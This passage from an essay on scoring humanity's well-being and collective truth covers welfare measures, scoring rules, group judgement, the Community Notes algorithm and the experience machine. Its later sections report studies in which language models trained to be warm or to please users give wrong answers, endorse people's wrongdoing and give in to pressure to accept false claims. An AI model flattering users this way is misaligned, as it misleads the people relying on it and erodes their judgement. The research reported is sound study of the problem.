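| United Kingdom | 78.7 | 75.2 | 96.6 |
| France | 80.1 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Russia | 67.1 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| South Africa | 60.9 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
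| China | 71.7 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| India | 62.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Malawi | 50.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

France comes much closer to the United States in welfare than in income because its people live longer, work less and are more equal. Short lives lower Russia's welfare by around 40 per cent. In seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare grew by an average of 3.1 per cent a year while income grew by 2.1 per cent, and rising life expectancy accounted for the difference.

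Income and welfare have a correlation of 0.98 across the 13 countries, so income is enough to identify which countries are well off. But a country's two figures typically differ by about 35 per cent, enough to matter when a government is choosing between growth and longer lives.

To fix the constant *u*, Jones and Klenow assume that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. With $5 million, the typical difference between welfare and income falls to 30 per cent, and with $7 million it rises to almost 40. The $6 million figure makes *u* equal to 5 when average American consumption is set to 1. Leaving aside leisure and inequality, a year of life in the United States is then worth 5 units, and a year in a country with a twentieth of its consumption is worth about 2. A year at 1/148 of American consumption is worth nothing, so this formula also has a neutral point, but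 it is based on consumption instead of life satisfaction.

People in Malawi lived about ten years less than South Africans, but shorter lives lower Malawi's measured welfare by only about 32 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for South Africa. This is because Malawians were poorer, so the calculation gives each lost year less value. Jones and Klenow think this goes too far for very poor countries, and they also try valuing every lost year at the American rate. The United States then comes out 796 times better off than Malawi, instead of 106 times.

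The formula leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety, political freedom and whether people's beliefs are true. The paper also tests versions in which extra consumption matters even more to the poor. In one of these, its imagined person would prefer death to life in Malawi, so the paper adds a constant large enough to make life worth living in every country. Most people would agree that life in Malawi is worth living, but that is a moral judgement, and the formula could not give an acceptable answer without it.

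## What collective truth could mean and how it could be scored

A society could score very well on Jones and Klenow's welfare measure while most of its members were wrong about history, science and their own government. A loss function that included truth would need a separate term for it, and whoever wrote that term would have to decide what it means for a group, rather than a person, to have the truth.

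### Four readings of collective truth

Suppose a town's drinking water contains a dangerous amount of lead. "Collective truth" could refer to any of these situations:

- Most residents believe, each for their own reasons, that the water contains lead.
- The residents believe it, and each of them knows that the others do.
- The water company has the test results on file, though hardly anyone has read them.
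- The residents all agree about the water, whether or not they are right.

A resident who knows about the lead can buy bottled water, but replacing the pipes takes a joint effort, and she may never propose it if she thinks she is the only one worried. People can therefore achieve more when they know they share a belief than when each holds it separately. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert went further, arguing in *On Social Facts* (1989) that there are "plural subjects", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes as one possible foundation for a collective theory of knowledge. On her account, a town council could believe as a body that the water is unsafe even if a few councillors privately doubted it.

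Much of what a modern society knows is in files, databases and the heads of a few specialists. No single person could design and build an airliner, but a large company can. Dante's goal was collective in this sense, since he thought only humanity as a whole could understand everything. Stored knowledge is easy to lose. If the only engineer who can interpret a town's test results retires, the town still has the results but can't do much with them.

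The philosopher Dunn shows that these readings call for different scores. Suppose two vaccine laboratories each have ten equally knowledgeable scientists. In one, every scientist specialises in a different area, and in the other, all ten know exactly the same things. If we average the scientists' individual scores, the laboratories tie, although the specialists know more between them. If we pool each laboratory's beliefs and score the pool, the specialists come out ahead.

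But pooling hides differences that matter in other cases. Suppose a predator is nearby, and nine out of ten members of one group realise this, but only eight out of ten in another. Both groups' pooled belief is that there is a predator, so they get the same score, even though one more member of the second group is in danger. Anyone writing a loss function for humanity would need to choose between the two methods or include a term for each.

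### Agreement and "our truth"

If a town's water contains lead, it will harm children even if everyone in the town agrees that the water is safe. A government that scored collective truth by agreement could lower its loss by closing the newspaper that reported the test results.

Goldman points out that most philosophers who study knowledge hold that a belief must be true to count as knowledge, however many people share it. He contrasts them with social constructivists, for whom knowledge is whatever a person or community believes. On the constructivist view, the town would know that its water was safe until it discovered the lead.

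People who talk about "our truth" often mean something more reasonable, perhaps that they have lived through something outsiders ignore. If residents say that a factory's closure ruined their town, while officials point to rising employment in the region, they may both be right. But then the damage to the town is a fact for the officials too, and they have overlooked it. The phrase "our truth" doesn't distinguish between what a group has experienced, what it believes and what is true. It also makes disagreement hard to express. If two groups each have their own truth about whether the water contains lead, they aren't contradicting each other, and a laboratory test couldn't show which of them is right.

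Agreement can still be good evidence. If ten laboratories test the water separately and all find lead, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But if nine of them copied the first, the ten results are no stronger evidence than one.

### The goal of believing truths and no falsehoods

A simple version of the goal is that people should believe every truth and no falsehoods. Treanor, in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, traces the usual understanding of this goal to William James, who insisted that "We must know the truth" and "we must avoid error" are two separate laws. Marian David likewise divides the goal into a positive part, believing truths, and a negative part, not believing falsehoods.

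The goals of believing truths and avoiding errors conflict. A person could believe every truth by believing everything, or avoid every error by believing nothing. Wayne Riggs compares a believer to a widget factory. Mr Nervous, a quality inspector, passes one working widget in a year and no defective ones. Ms Careless passes 90,000 that work and 10,000 that don't. If each defective widget cancels *w* working ones, Ms Careless has done better as long as *w* is less than about 9. We can't work out what *w* should be from the instruction to make working widgets and avoid defective ones.

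Public bodies have good reasons to differ in how they weigh accepting a false claim against missing a true one. A drug regulator would rather wait for more evidence than approve something harmful, while an office that watches for epidemics accepts many false alarms to catch one real outbreak. A loss function for all of humanity's beliefs would need either a single weighting that suits neither body or a separate weighting for each kind of question.

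A score that counts true beliefs would also reward trivial ones. Goldman's example is the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, and Ernest Sosa's is the distance between two grains of sand in the Sahara. A society that employed millions of people to measure such distances could acquire more true beliefs than one that was curing diseases.

Treanor thinks it is a mistake to count truths at all. "Mark is a bachelor" says more about Mark than "Jane is female" says about Jane, so learning it should count for more. Splitting it into three truths, that Mark is an adult, male and unmarried, might account for the difference, but "it is raining" doesn't split up so neatly. If it counts as one truth, then "there is precipitation", which says less, would have to count as less than one. Infinite sets of beliefs are an even bigger problem for counting. Someone who believes of every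 point on a one-inch line that it is a point has infinitely many true beliefs, and adding everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would not make the number any larger.

Treanor would instead ask how closely a person's picture of the world resembles the world. He imagines three robots that form beliefs about the cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. The first pictures a deflating football there. The second gets the mountain's shape right but has the wrong kind of rock, mayonnaise in place of glaciers and water in place of air. The third gets everything right except that its mountain is a millimetre too short. Anyone could rank the three pictures by accuracy without counting each robot's true beliefs.

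This explains why some truths matter more than others and makes gaining truth and avoiding error parts of one goal. But Treanor admits that nobody has a good theory of similarity. Without one, we can rank the robots but can't say whether a society that understands cancer has a more accurate picture than one that understands the Roman Empire. A practical loss function would probably need a weighted list of questions. The weights would often reflect how the answers affect people's lives, which leaves open whether truth is also good in itself.

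### Grading degrees of belief

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), Goldman proposed scoring a person's belief by the probability they give to the true answer to a question, and a group by the average over its members. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) repeats his example of four people who give a true claim probabilities of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, an average of 0.55. After a social practice, such as a debate, they give it 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The average rises to 0.75, so the practice scores a gain of 0.2, even though it lowered one person's probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

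Goldman counts only questions that interest the person, so memorizing a telephone directory wouldn't raise the score of someone with no interest in the numbers. But a society could then raise its score by losing interest in questions it gets wrong.

The average also hides how beliefs are spread. Suppose two towns have lead in their water. In the first, everyone gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the water contains lead. In the second, 70 per cent of people are certain that it does and 30 per cent are certain that it doesn't. Both towns score 0.7, but 30 per cent of people in the second would let their children drink the water without worrying about lead.

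The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities, is different for the two towns. It is a squared error, like the one for the noon temperature. Someone who gives a claim a probability of *x* has a loss of (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. In the first town everyone's loss is 0.3², so the mean is 0.09. In the second, the mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

Goldman's measure has a further defect, which is that it rewards exaggeration. Suppose Vera thinks there is a 0.7 chance of lead and has to report a probability *r*. Her expected score is

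0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*,

which keeps rising until *r* = 1. She expects 0.58 if she is honest and 0.7 if she claims to be certain. Under the Brier score her expected loss is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*²,

which is 0.30 at *r* = 1, 0.25 at 0.5, and lowest, at 0.21, when she reports 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if honesty gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is proper and Goldman's linear measure is improper. Goldman could reply that he is evaluating beliefs and not collecting reports. But if Vera formed her beliefs to maximise his measure, she would become certain on evidence that only supports 0.7.

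More than one scoring rule is proper. The logarithmic rule, for example, sets the loss to −log of the probability given to the truth. Under this rule, the second town's loss is infinite because some residents assigned the truth zero probability.

The mean Brier loss for a true claim is equal to

(1 − average belief)² + variance of the beliefs.

Both towns have an average belief of 0.7, which contributes 0.09 to the mean loss, and disagreement adds 0.21 in the second town. The rule therefore rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Suppose only 30 per cent of people in another town are certain there is lead and the rest are certain there is none. The mean loss is 0.70. If everyone moved to the average belief of 0.3, the loss would fall to 0.49, but nobody would think lead likely any more, so the town would have lost the people who might have persuaded the others.

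Averages can also mislead when the group changes. An example adapted from Dunn starts with two schools of 100 students each. Every student has an accuracy score of 99 at the first school and 49 at the second. A year later, the first has 85 students who score 100, and the second has 100 who score 50. The average has risen at both schools, yet the average for all the students has fallen from 74 to 73. Dunn therefore prefers the total to the average.

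But a total can rank a huge population of barely accurate people above a small, very well-informed one. Dunn responds by setting the zero point so high that anyone above it is already well informed. A total of Brier losses would need a similar change. Everyone with an imperfect belief adds to it, so, like a total of DALYs, it would be lowest if there were no people.

All these scores require someone to know the truth. Goldman thought a clear definition was worth having even if nobody could apply it, just as a company benefits from stating what it wants in a job applicant. Olsson replies that writing down the requirements is a waste of time if nobody can tell whether an applicant meets them. His own solution relies on many practices being equally reliable whatever the true answer is. If a meteorologist is right equally often on wet and dry days, we can score the practice of asking her without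 knowing whether it will rain tomorrow.

Where reliability depends on the answer, as with many medical tests, Olsson weights the two cases by their probability:

value = P(*p*) × value if *p* is true + P(not *p*) × value if *p* is false.

He cites an estimate that 0.3 per cent of adults in Western and Central Europe had HIV. A test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both infected and uninfected people has a value of 0.99 if people believe the result. Assuming without a test that everybody is uninfected has a value of 0.997. The assumption gets a higher value because the score counts a missed infection no more heavily than a false alarm. A society could estimate the reliability of its institutions from questions that have been settled, but it would still have to decide which mistakes matter most.

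### Three judges and an inconsistent verdict

To score a group's pooled beliefs, we first need a way to work out what the group believes. Taking a majority vote on each question can produce contradictions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract, which requires both that the contract forbade the act and that the defendant did it.

| Judge | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
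|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both requirements and rejects what follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. For questions connected in this way, no procedure meets all of the following conditions:

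1. It works for any consistent set of judgments the members might hold.
2. It gives every member equal influence.
3. It settles each question by the members' answers to that question alone, and treats all questions alike.
4. Its results are always complete and consistent.

Arrow's theorem is a similar result about rankings.

The court could avoid this problem by voting on the two requirements and deducing the verdict, which gives up condition 3. It could also vote only on liability and leave the reasons open, which gives up a complete set of judgments. The choice affects how often the court is right. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each requirement, independently of everything else. If the defendant is liable, voting on the requirements gives the correct verdict 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for voting on liability. If neither requirement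 holds, voting on the requirements is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for voting on liability. Voting on the requirements identifies more of the defendants who are liable but also wrongly holds more defendants liable, so choosing a procedure involves the same balance that James described.

### When sharing information makes a group less accurate

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, finds no simple answer to whether people become better informed by sharing what they know with more people. In one model, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the first person has announced "red". They must have drawn at least two reds, so your combined evidence is either evenly split or favours red. If two more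 people also say "red", you should too, and everyone after you will reason the same way.

The whole group can therefore announce the wrong colour even if most of its members drew mostly blue. Following the others is reasonable for each person, but it hides that person's own draw from everyone who comes later. Zollman reports that laboratory experiments largely confirm this for groups, though individuals don't behave exactly as the model predicts. In this model, the group would do better if people announced their draws instead of their conclusions.

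Sharing the evidence itself can also lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In a model that Zollman studied in 2007, researchers choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time, but they know only that treatment B's success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The true rate is 50.1. In each round, every researcher gives the treatment they prefer to 1,000 patients, then updates their beliefs on their own results and those of their contacts. Giving A provides no new evidence about B, so if all the researchers come to prefer A, nobody tests B again and the mistake is permanent.

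The treatments are so similar that about 46 per cent of batches would show B working less than half the time. When everyone sees every result, a run of such batches can lead the whole community to give up on B. If the researchers are instead arranged in a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, some will probably miss those results and keep testing B. Zollman found that sparser networks learned more slowly but more often settled on the better treatment.

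Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of parameter values, using at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell to under two percentage points when B worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank as communities grew or researchers collected more data in each round. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment but took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected network found it 99.12 per cent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds.

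A loss function would have to weigh that delay against the risk of permanent error. If we count every round before agreement as a failure, the ring does better only after roughly 220,000 rounds. This exaggerates the harm of waiting, since many researchers prefer B long before everyone does, but it suggests how patient a society would have to be.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when a question is hard, with few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Even then, they see better remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing both options or requiring more data before anyone gives one up. They doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the model, though they mention two experiments that found some evidence of a similar effect. Their results give a society little reason to restrict communication in general, but good reason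 to protect people who keep investigating an unpopular idea.

### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, already uses a loss function to decide which corrections people see. Its Community Notes system, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which they developed at Twitter. It codes a "helpful" rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating as

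μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where *u* is the user and *n* the note. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoints and leniency don't explain.

The algorithm looks for the numbers that minimise the sum, over all ratings, of

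(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²).

The first term is squared error. The others penalise large numbers, a technique called regularisation, and the penalty on the *i* terms is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints.

Suppose only users with *f*ᵤ = 1 have rated a note, and they all like it. To raise its predicted ratings by 0.5, the algorithm can set *f*ₙ to 0.5, for a penalty of 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, or set *i*ₙ to 0.5, for a penalty of 0.0375. Attributing the ratings to viewpoint therefore incurs the smaller penalty. Now suppose users with *f*ᵤ = −1 like the note as well. Setting *f*ₙ to 0.5 would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so only a higher *i*ₙ can account for both sides' approval. In the 2022 version, the public sees a note if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

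This loss function measures how well the algorithm predicts ratings, not whether notes are true. Agreement between opposed raters stands in for accuracy. The reasoning is like that for the ten laboratories. If people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, its quality is a likelier explanation than their politics. The proxy fails when both sides share a mistake or when one side won't accept a correct note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses a single number for each user's viewpoint, so the algorithm can't represent two independent political divisions.

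The 2022 version also ignored raters who matched the provisional verdict on fewer than 66 per cent of the notes used to assess them. This removed careless and malicious raters, but also anyone who was often right when the consensus was wrong. Zollman's model gives a reason to keep such people.

In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note that the algorithm had selected were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment on the platform, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts. These results show that the notes persuade people, but a well-written false note might also do so. Many people still called a post accurate after seeing the note. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that these people accepted the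 correction but felt the post expressed some larger truth. The phrase "our truth" also blurs the distinction between factual accuracy and this larger truth.

More recent evidence on accuracy is encouraging but indirect. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowds checked facts about as accurately as experts. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that, among posts people had asked to have verified, inaccurate ones received visible notes more often than accurate ones in every topic. This suggests that notes tend to appear on the right posts, though the notes themselves could contain mistakes.

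Few of these posts had a visible note. In the same October 2026 paper, the share ranged from 1.9 per cent in sport to 5.1 per cent in technology. Around half of the posts were accurate, but even if every note had gone to an inaccurate one, most inaccurate posts would have had none. *Better with Experience* (2026) counted 48,295 notes on health. Only 13 per cent received a verdict from raters, and 10 per cent earned the "helpful" rating that makes a note public.

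Notes also arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median time from a misleading health post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and that rating took another 7.2 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later take longer to be rated helpful and succeed less often. According to a contributor to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 after public criticism of these delays.

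Some of this is deliberate, because Wojcik and colleagues cared more about avoiding bad notes than about catching every misleading post. The loss function can't show whether they struck the right balance, because it covers only the ratings people have given. A false post that nobody has annotated adds nothing to the loss, however many people believe it.

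## When well-being and truth conflict

A loss function with one term for well-being and another for truth treats them as separate goals. But if truth matters only because it helps people live well, well-being is the only goal, and truth doesn't need its own term.

### Whether truth matters in itself

People who think truth matters only as a means to well-being can argue from two premises:

1. Nothing matters in the end except how well lives go.
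2. Having a true belief is not in itself part of a life going well.

Bentham accepted both premises, and it follows from them that truth matters only through its effects on people's lives. This instrumental view explains why a truth about a vaccine is worth more than a truth about grains of sand. It also gives societies strong reasons to seek the truth, because a society that is badly wrong about medicine will suffer for it.

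Objective-list theorists who include knowledge on their list reject premise 2, since they think being deceived is bad for a person even if it has no further effects. Others reject premise 1, because they think knowledge makes the world better whether or not anyone benefits. If *W* is well-being and *T* is truth, these views lead to different loss functions:

- On the instrumental view, *L* = −*W*.
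- If knowledge is part of well-being, *L* is still −*W*, but *W* now includes what people know.
- If truth is good independently of well-being, *L* = −(*W* + *kT*), where *k* is the weight on truth.

The argument against the instrumental view is that if truth were only a means, a false belief could make things worse only by affecting how someone's life went in other ways. But some false beliefs seem to make things worse even without such effects. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all pretending, and few people would want that life for their own child.

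A defender of the instrumental view can reply that people usually discover deception and are hurt by it, and that we can't ignore this even when told to. The businessman also lacks love and respect, so the case may show only that love and respect are valuable. If his family had loved him and he had been wrong about the distance to the nearest star, hardly anyone would pity him. At most, the example shows that some truths matter in themselves, mainly truths about a person's own life.

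### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known test. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thought we should refuse because we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people could make. Only the last reason is directly about truth.

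Most people do refuse. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine, or leaned that way, and 13 per cent said they would. But people who refuse also get to keep the life they have, so they may be attached to the status quo rather than to reality.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked small groups of students to imagine they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. Only 13 per cent chose to leave when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with 50 per cent when they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco and 54 per cent when he gave no details. If people cared about reality as much as their usual refusals to enter the machine suggest, far more should have left for Monaco.

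Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84 per cent of his respondents refused Nozick's original offer. He asked others to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine without knowing it, so that neither option was the status quo, and 55 per cent chose the machine. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent accepted the machine but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would give them similar experiences, so some of the reluctance seems to be about the physical equipment.

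These surveys undermine the argument that reality must be very valuable because nearly everyone refuses the machine. Reality may still have some value, since in several versions about half of the respondents gave up pleasure for it. The members of a society choosing the weight *k* would probably disagree about whether *k* should be above zero.

### Comforting illusions and dangerous knowledge

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people tend to have mild illusions, thinking too well of themselves, overestimating their control over events and being too optimistic about their futures. Some of the evidence came from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. Students who weren't depressed overestimated their control when the light came on often, while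 depressed students were more accurate.

This result has not held up well. Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with two new samples and did not find that depressed people were more realistic. Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder had already challenged the wider theory in 1995. They compared people's self-descriptions with descriptions by others who knew or had assessed them, and found that those who flattered themselves tended to have poor social skills.

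The largest review, by Michael Dufner and colleagues in 2019, covered 299 samples and about 127,000 people. People with inflated views of themselves were more satisfied with life, less depressed and better adjusted later on. Other people liked them more at first, but this advantage disappeared with longer acquaintance. Taylor and Brown seem to be right that some illusions feel good to the person who has them. But part of the link may be an artefact, because people who exaggerate their talents may also exaggerate their happiness. A survey of one person's satisfaction also leaves out any harm to friends and colleagues.

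Some knowledge benefits the person who has it but endangers others. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is one example. Even the idea that a weapon is possible can be dangerous, and so can drawing attention to one of many ideas that are already public.

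Suppose that publishing a virus's sequence would save 1,000 lives by speeding up a treatment, but might help someone carry out an attack that would kill 10 million people. On expected deaths alone, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. Anyone who also values truth for itself would accept a slightly higher chance. Keeping the sequence secret would reduce "collective truth" if that means what most people believe, but not if it means what a society's institutions know, since a secure laboratory could store the sequence. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard describes a risk and doesn't imply that anyone should suppress the information, though a government could easily use it as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, such as lead in the water.

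### Language models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a language model to make people feel good makes it less accurate. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, covers five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained each model further on the results. They then compared the original and warmer versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

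On plain questions, warm models were on average 7.43 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone did not seem to cause the extra errors.

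Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this in a 2026 preprint, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind without changing the tone, and the models still became less reliable. Llama-8b, for example, solved 25 per cent of school mathematics problems, down from 39 per cent. The researchers conclude that much of the damage comes from training on casual conversations that don't resemble the tests.

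The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues left Llama-8b out of their cold-style check, and it was the only one of their models to lose general knowledge after warmth training. Small models may be easy to damage with any further training, especially extensive training.

Some of the preprint's own results still suggest that warmth can hurt performance. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73 to 62 per cent. They hadn't trained the model to be warm, so training can't explain the fall. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher on trivia than under any of their other instructions. In another experiment, they trained three models on material that matched the tests, either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone suited to each subject. On a test of whether models contradict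 themselves under pressure, all three did better when the tone varied, with Llama scoring 0.42 instead of 0.27.

The conflict is therefore mostly between accuracy and indiscriminate warmth. A doctor can be kind about a diagnosis without changing it, and a model can apparently learn to do something similar.

### Flattering models and the people who use them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51 per cent of cases.

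The paper also reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical model. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained its model on such ratings would tend to make it more flattering.

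Nobody can check who was right in those 800 disputes, so the experiment measures conviction rather than accuracy. The other two experiments come closer to testing accuracy, because they used imagined disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattery made participants feel more in the right there too. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

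In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted that training on users' preferences predictably produces flattery, but raised questions about the method and interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single group of humans is a perfect standard, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

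*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a preprint by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), compared using a flattering model with using no AI. The study gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions from a set of 30 and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who used it moved away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with correct answers. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82 per cent predicted the opposite effect on people's leanings. A more flattering version moved people less, which made its advice less useful. Users also enjoyed that version less, which casts doubt on the idea that companies will profit from ever more flattery.

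Users seem to dislike getting less flattery than they already do, though they may not want more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a model four personalities. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9 per cent of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent if told to flatter strongly. In studies with about 400 people, users found the accurate personality less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet the personality made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions or how well they wrote.

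Warning people about a chatbot's flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered study that recruited 2,800 people. A warning banner above the chat changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

All these studies measure users' approval or satisfaction shortly after a conversation, which is not the same as well-being. Someone who feels vindicated and never apologises may lose a friend. Over three weeks, people who used a flattering model became almost as inclined to ask AI for advice as to ask those close to them, according to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In such cases, the flattering answer may be worse for both truth and well-being, and the two would seem to conflict only if well-being were measured by how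 people feel at the time.

### Choosing a formula

When well-being and truth do conflict, a loss function needs a formula for combining them. Turning several objectives into one number is known as scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum. Suppose a society has three options, with higher scores being better:

| Option | Well-being | Truth | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
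| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

In A, people are happy and deluded, in C they are well informed and miserable, and B is a modest compromise. All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another reduces either well-being or truth.

If well-being has weight *w* and truth has weight 1 − *w*, then A scores 10*w*, C scores 10(1 − *w*), and B scores 4 whatever the weights are. At least one of the weights is one half or more, so A or C always scores at least 5. No weighted sum will select B, even if everybody thinks it is best. On a graph, this is because B lies on the inner side of the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5).

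Multiplying the scores instead of adding them puts B first. Two officials could therefore agree on every score and value both goals equally, but still choose differently because one adds and the other multiplies. Adding assumes that a point of truth is always worth the same amount of well-being. When we multiply, a small gain in truth is worth *W*/*T* times as much as an equal gain in well-being, which is the same amount at (4, 4) but nine times as much at (9, 1). Multiplying suits people who think each goal matters more as it becomes scarcer.

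Ranking outcomes by the product depends on where each scale has its zero. If we add 10 to every score, A and C each get 20 × 10 = 200 and B gets 14 × 14 = 196, so B now comes last. This matters because nobody knows where the neutral point for well-being lies. Negative scores also cause absurd results, since an outcome that scores −2 and −3 gets a product of 6 and ranks above one that scores 1 and 5.

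Judging each option by its lower score would also favour B, but this rule can give a different ranking from the product. For example, (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (4, 9) but a lower product. Eckersley discusses a smoother version of the minimum rule and more complicated ways of combining objectives, and concludes that all of them involve some exchange rate that is hard to justify.

The choice of formula matters even more when outcomes depend on chance. A coin toss between A and C gives an expected score of 5 for well-being and 5 for truth, better than B on both. Anyone who cares only about these averages would prefer the coin toss. But whichever way it lands, the society ends up with either no truth or no well-being, so the expected product is 0, compared with 16 for B.

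### Goods that may not share a scale

All these formulas assume that some exchange rate exists, even if it varies. The small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used, gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose one country has well-being of 8 and truth of 3, and another has the reverse. After thinking it over, you can't say that either is better. If they were equal, raising the first country's well-being to 8.1 would make it better than the second. But it probably still wouldn't seem better, so the two countries were not equal.

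Raz concludes that such goods are incommensurable. Chang thinks they can still be compared. She imagines a bad sculptor called Talentlessi, who is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, and improves him a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. She doubts that any single small improvement could make a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart no longer comparable. She concludes that Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Since he is neither better than Mozart, worse, nor equally good, she says they are "on a par".

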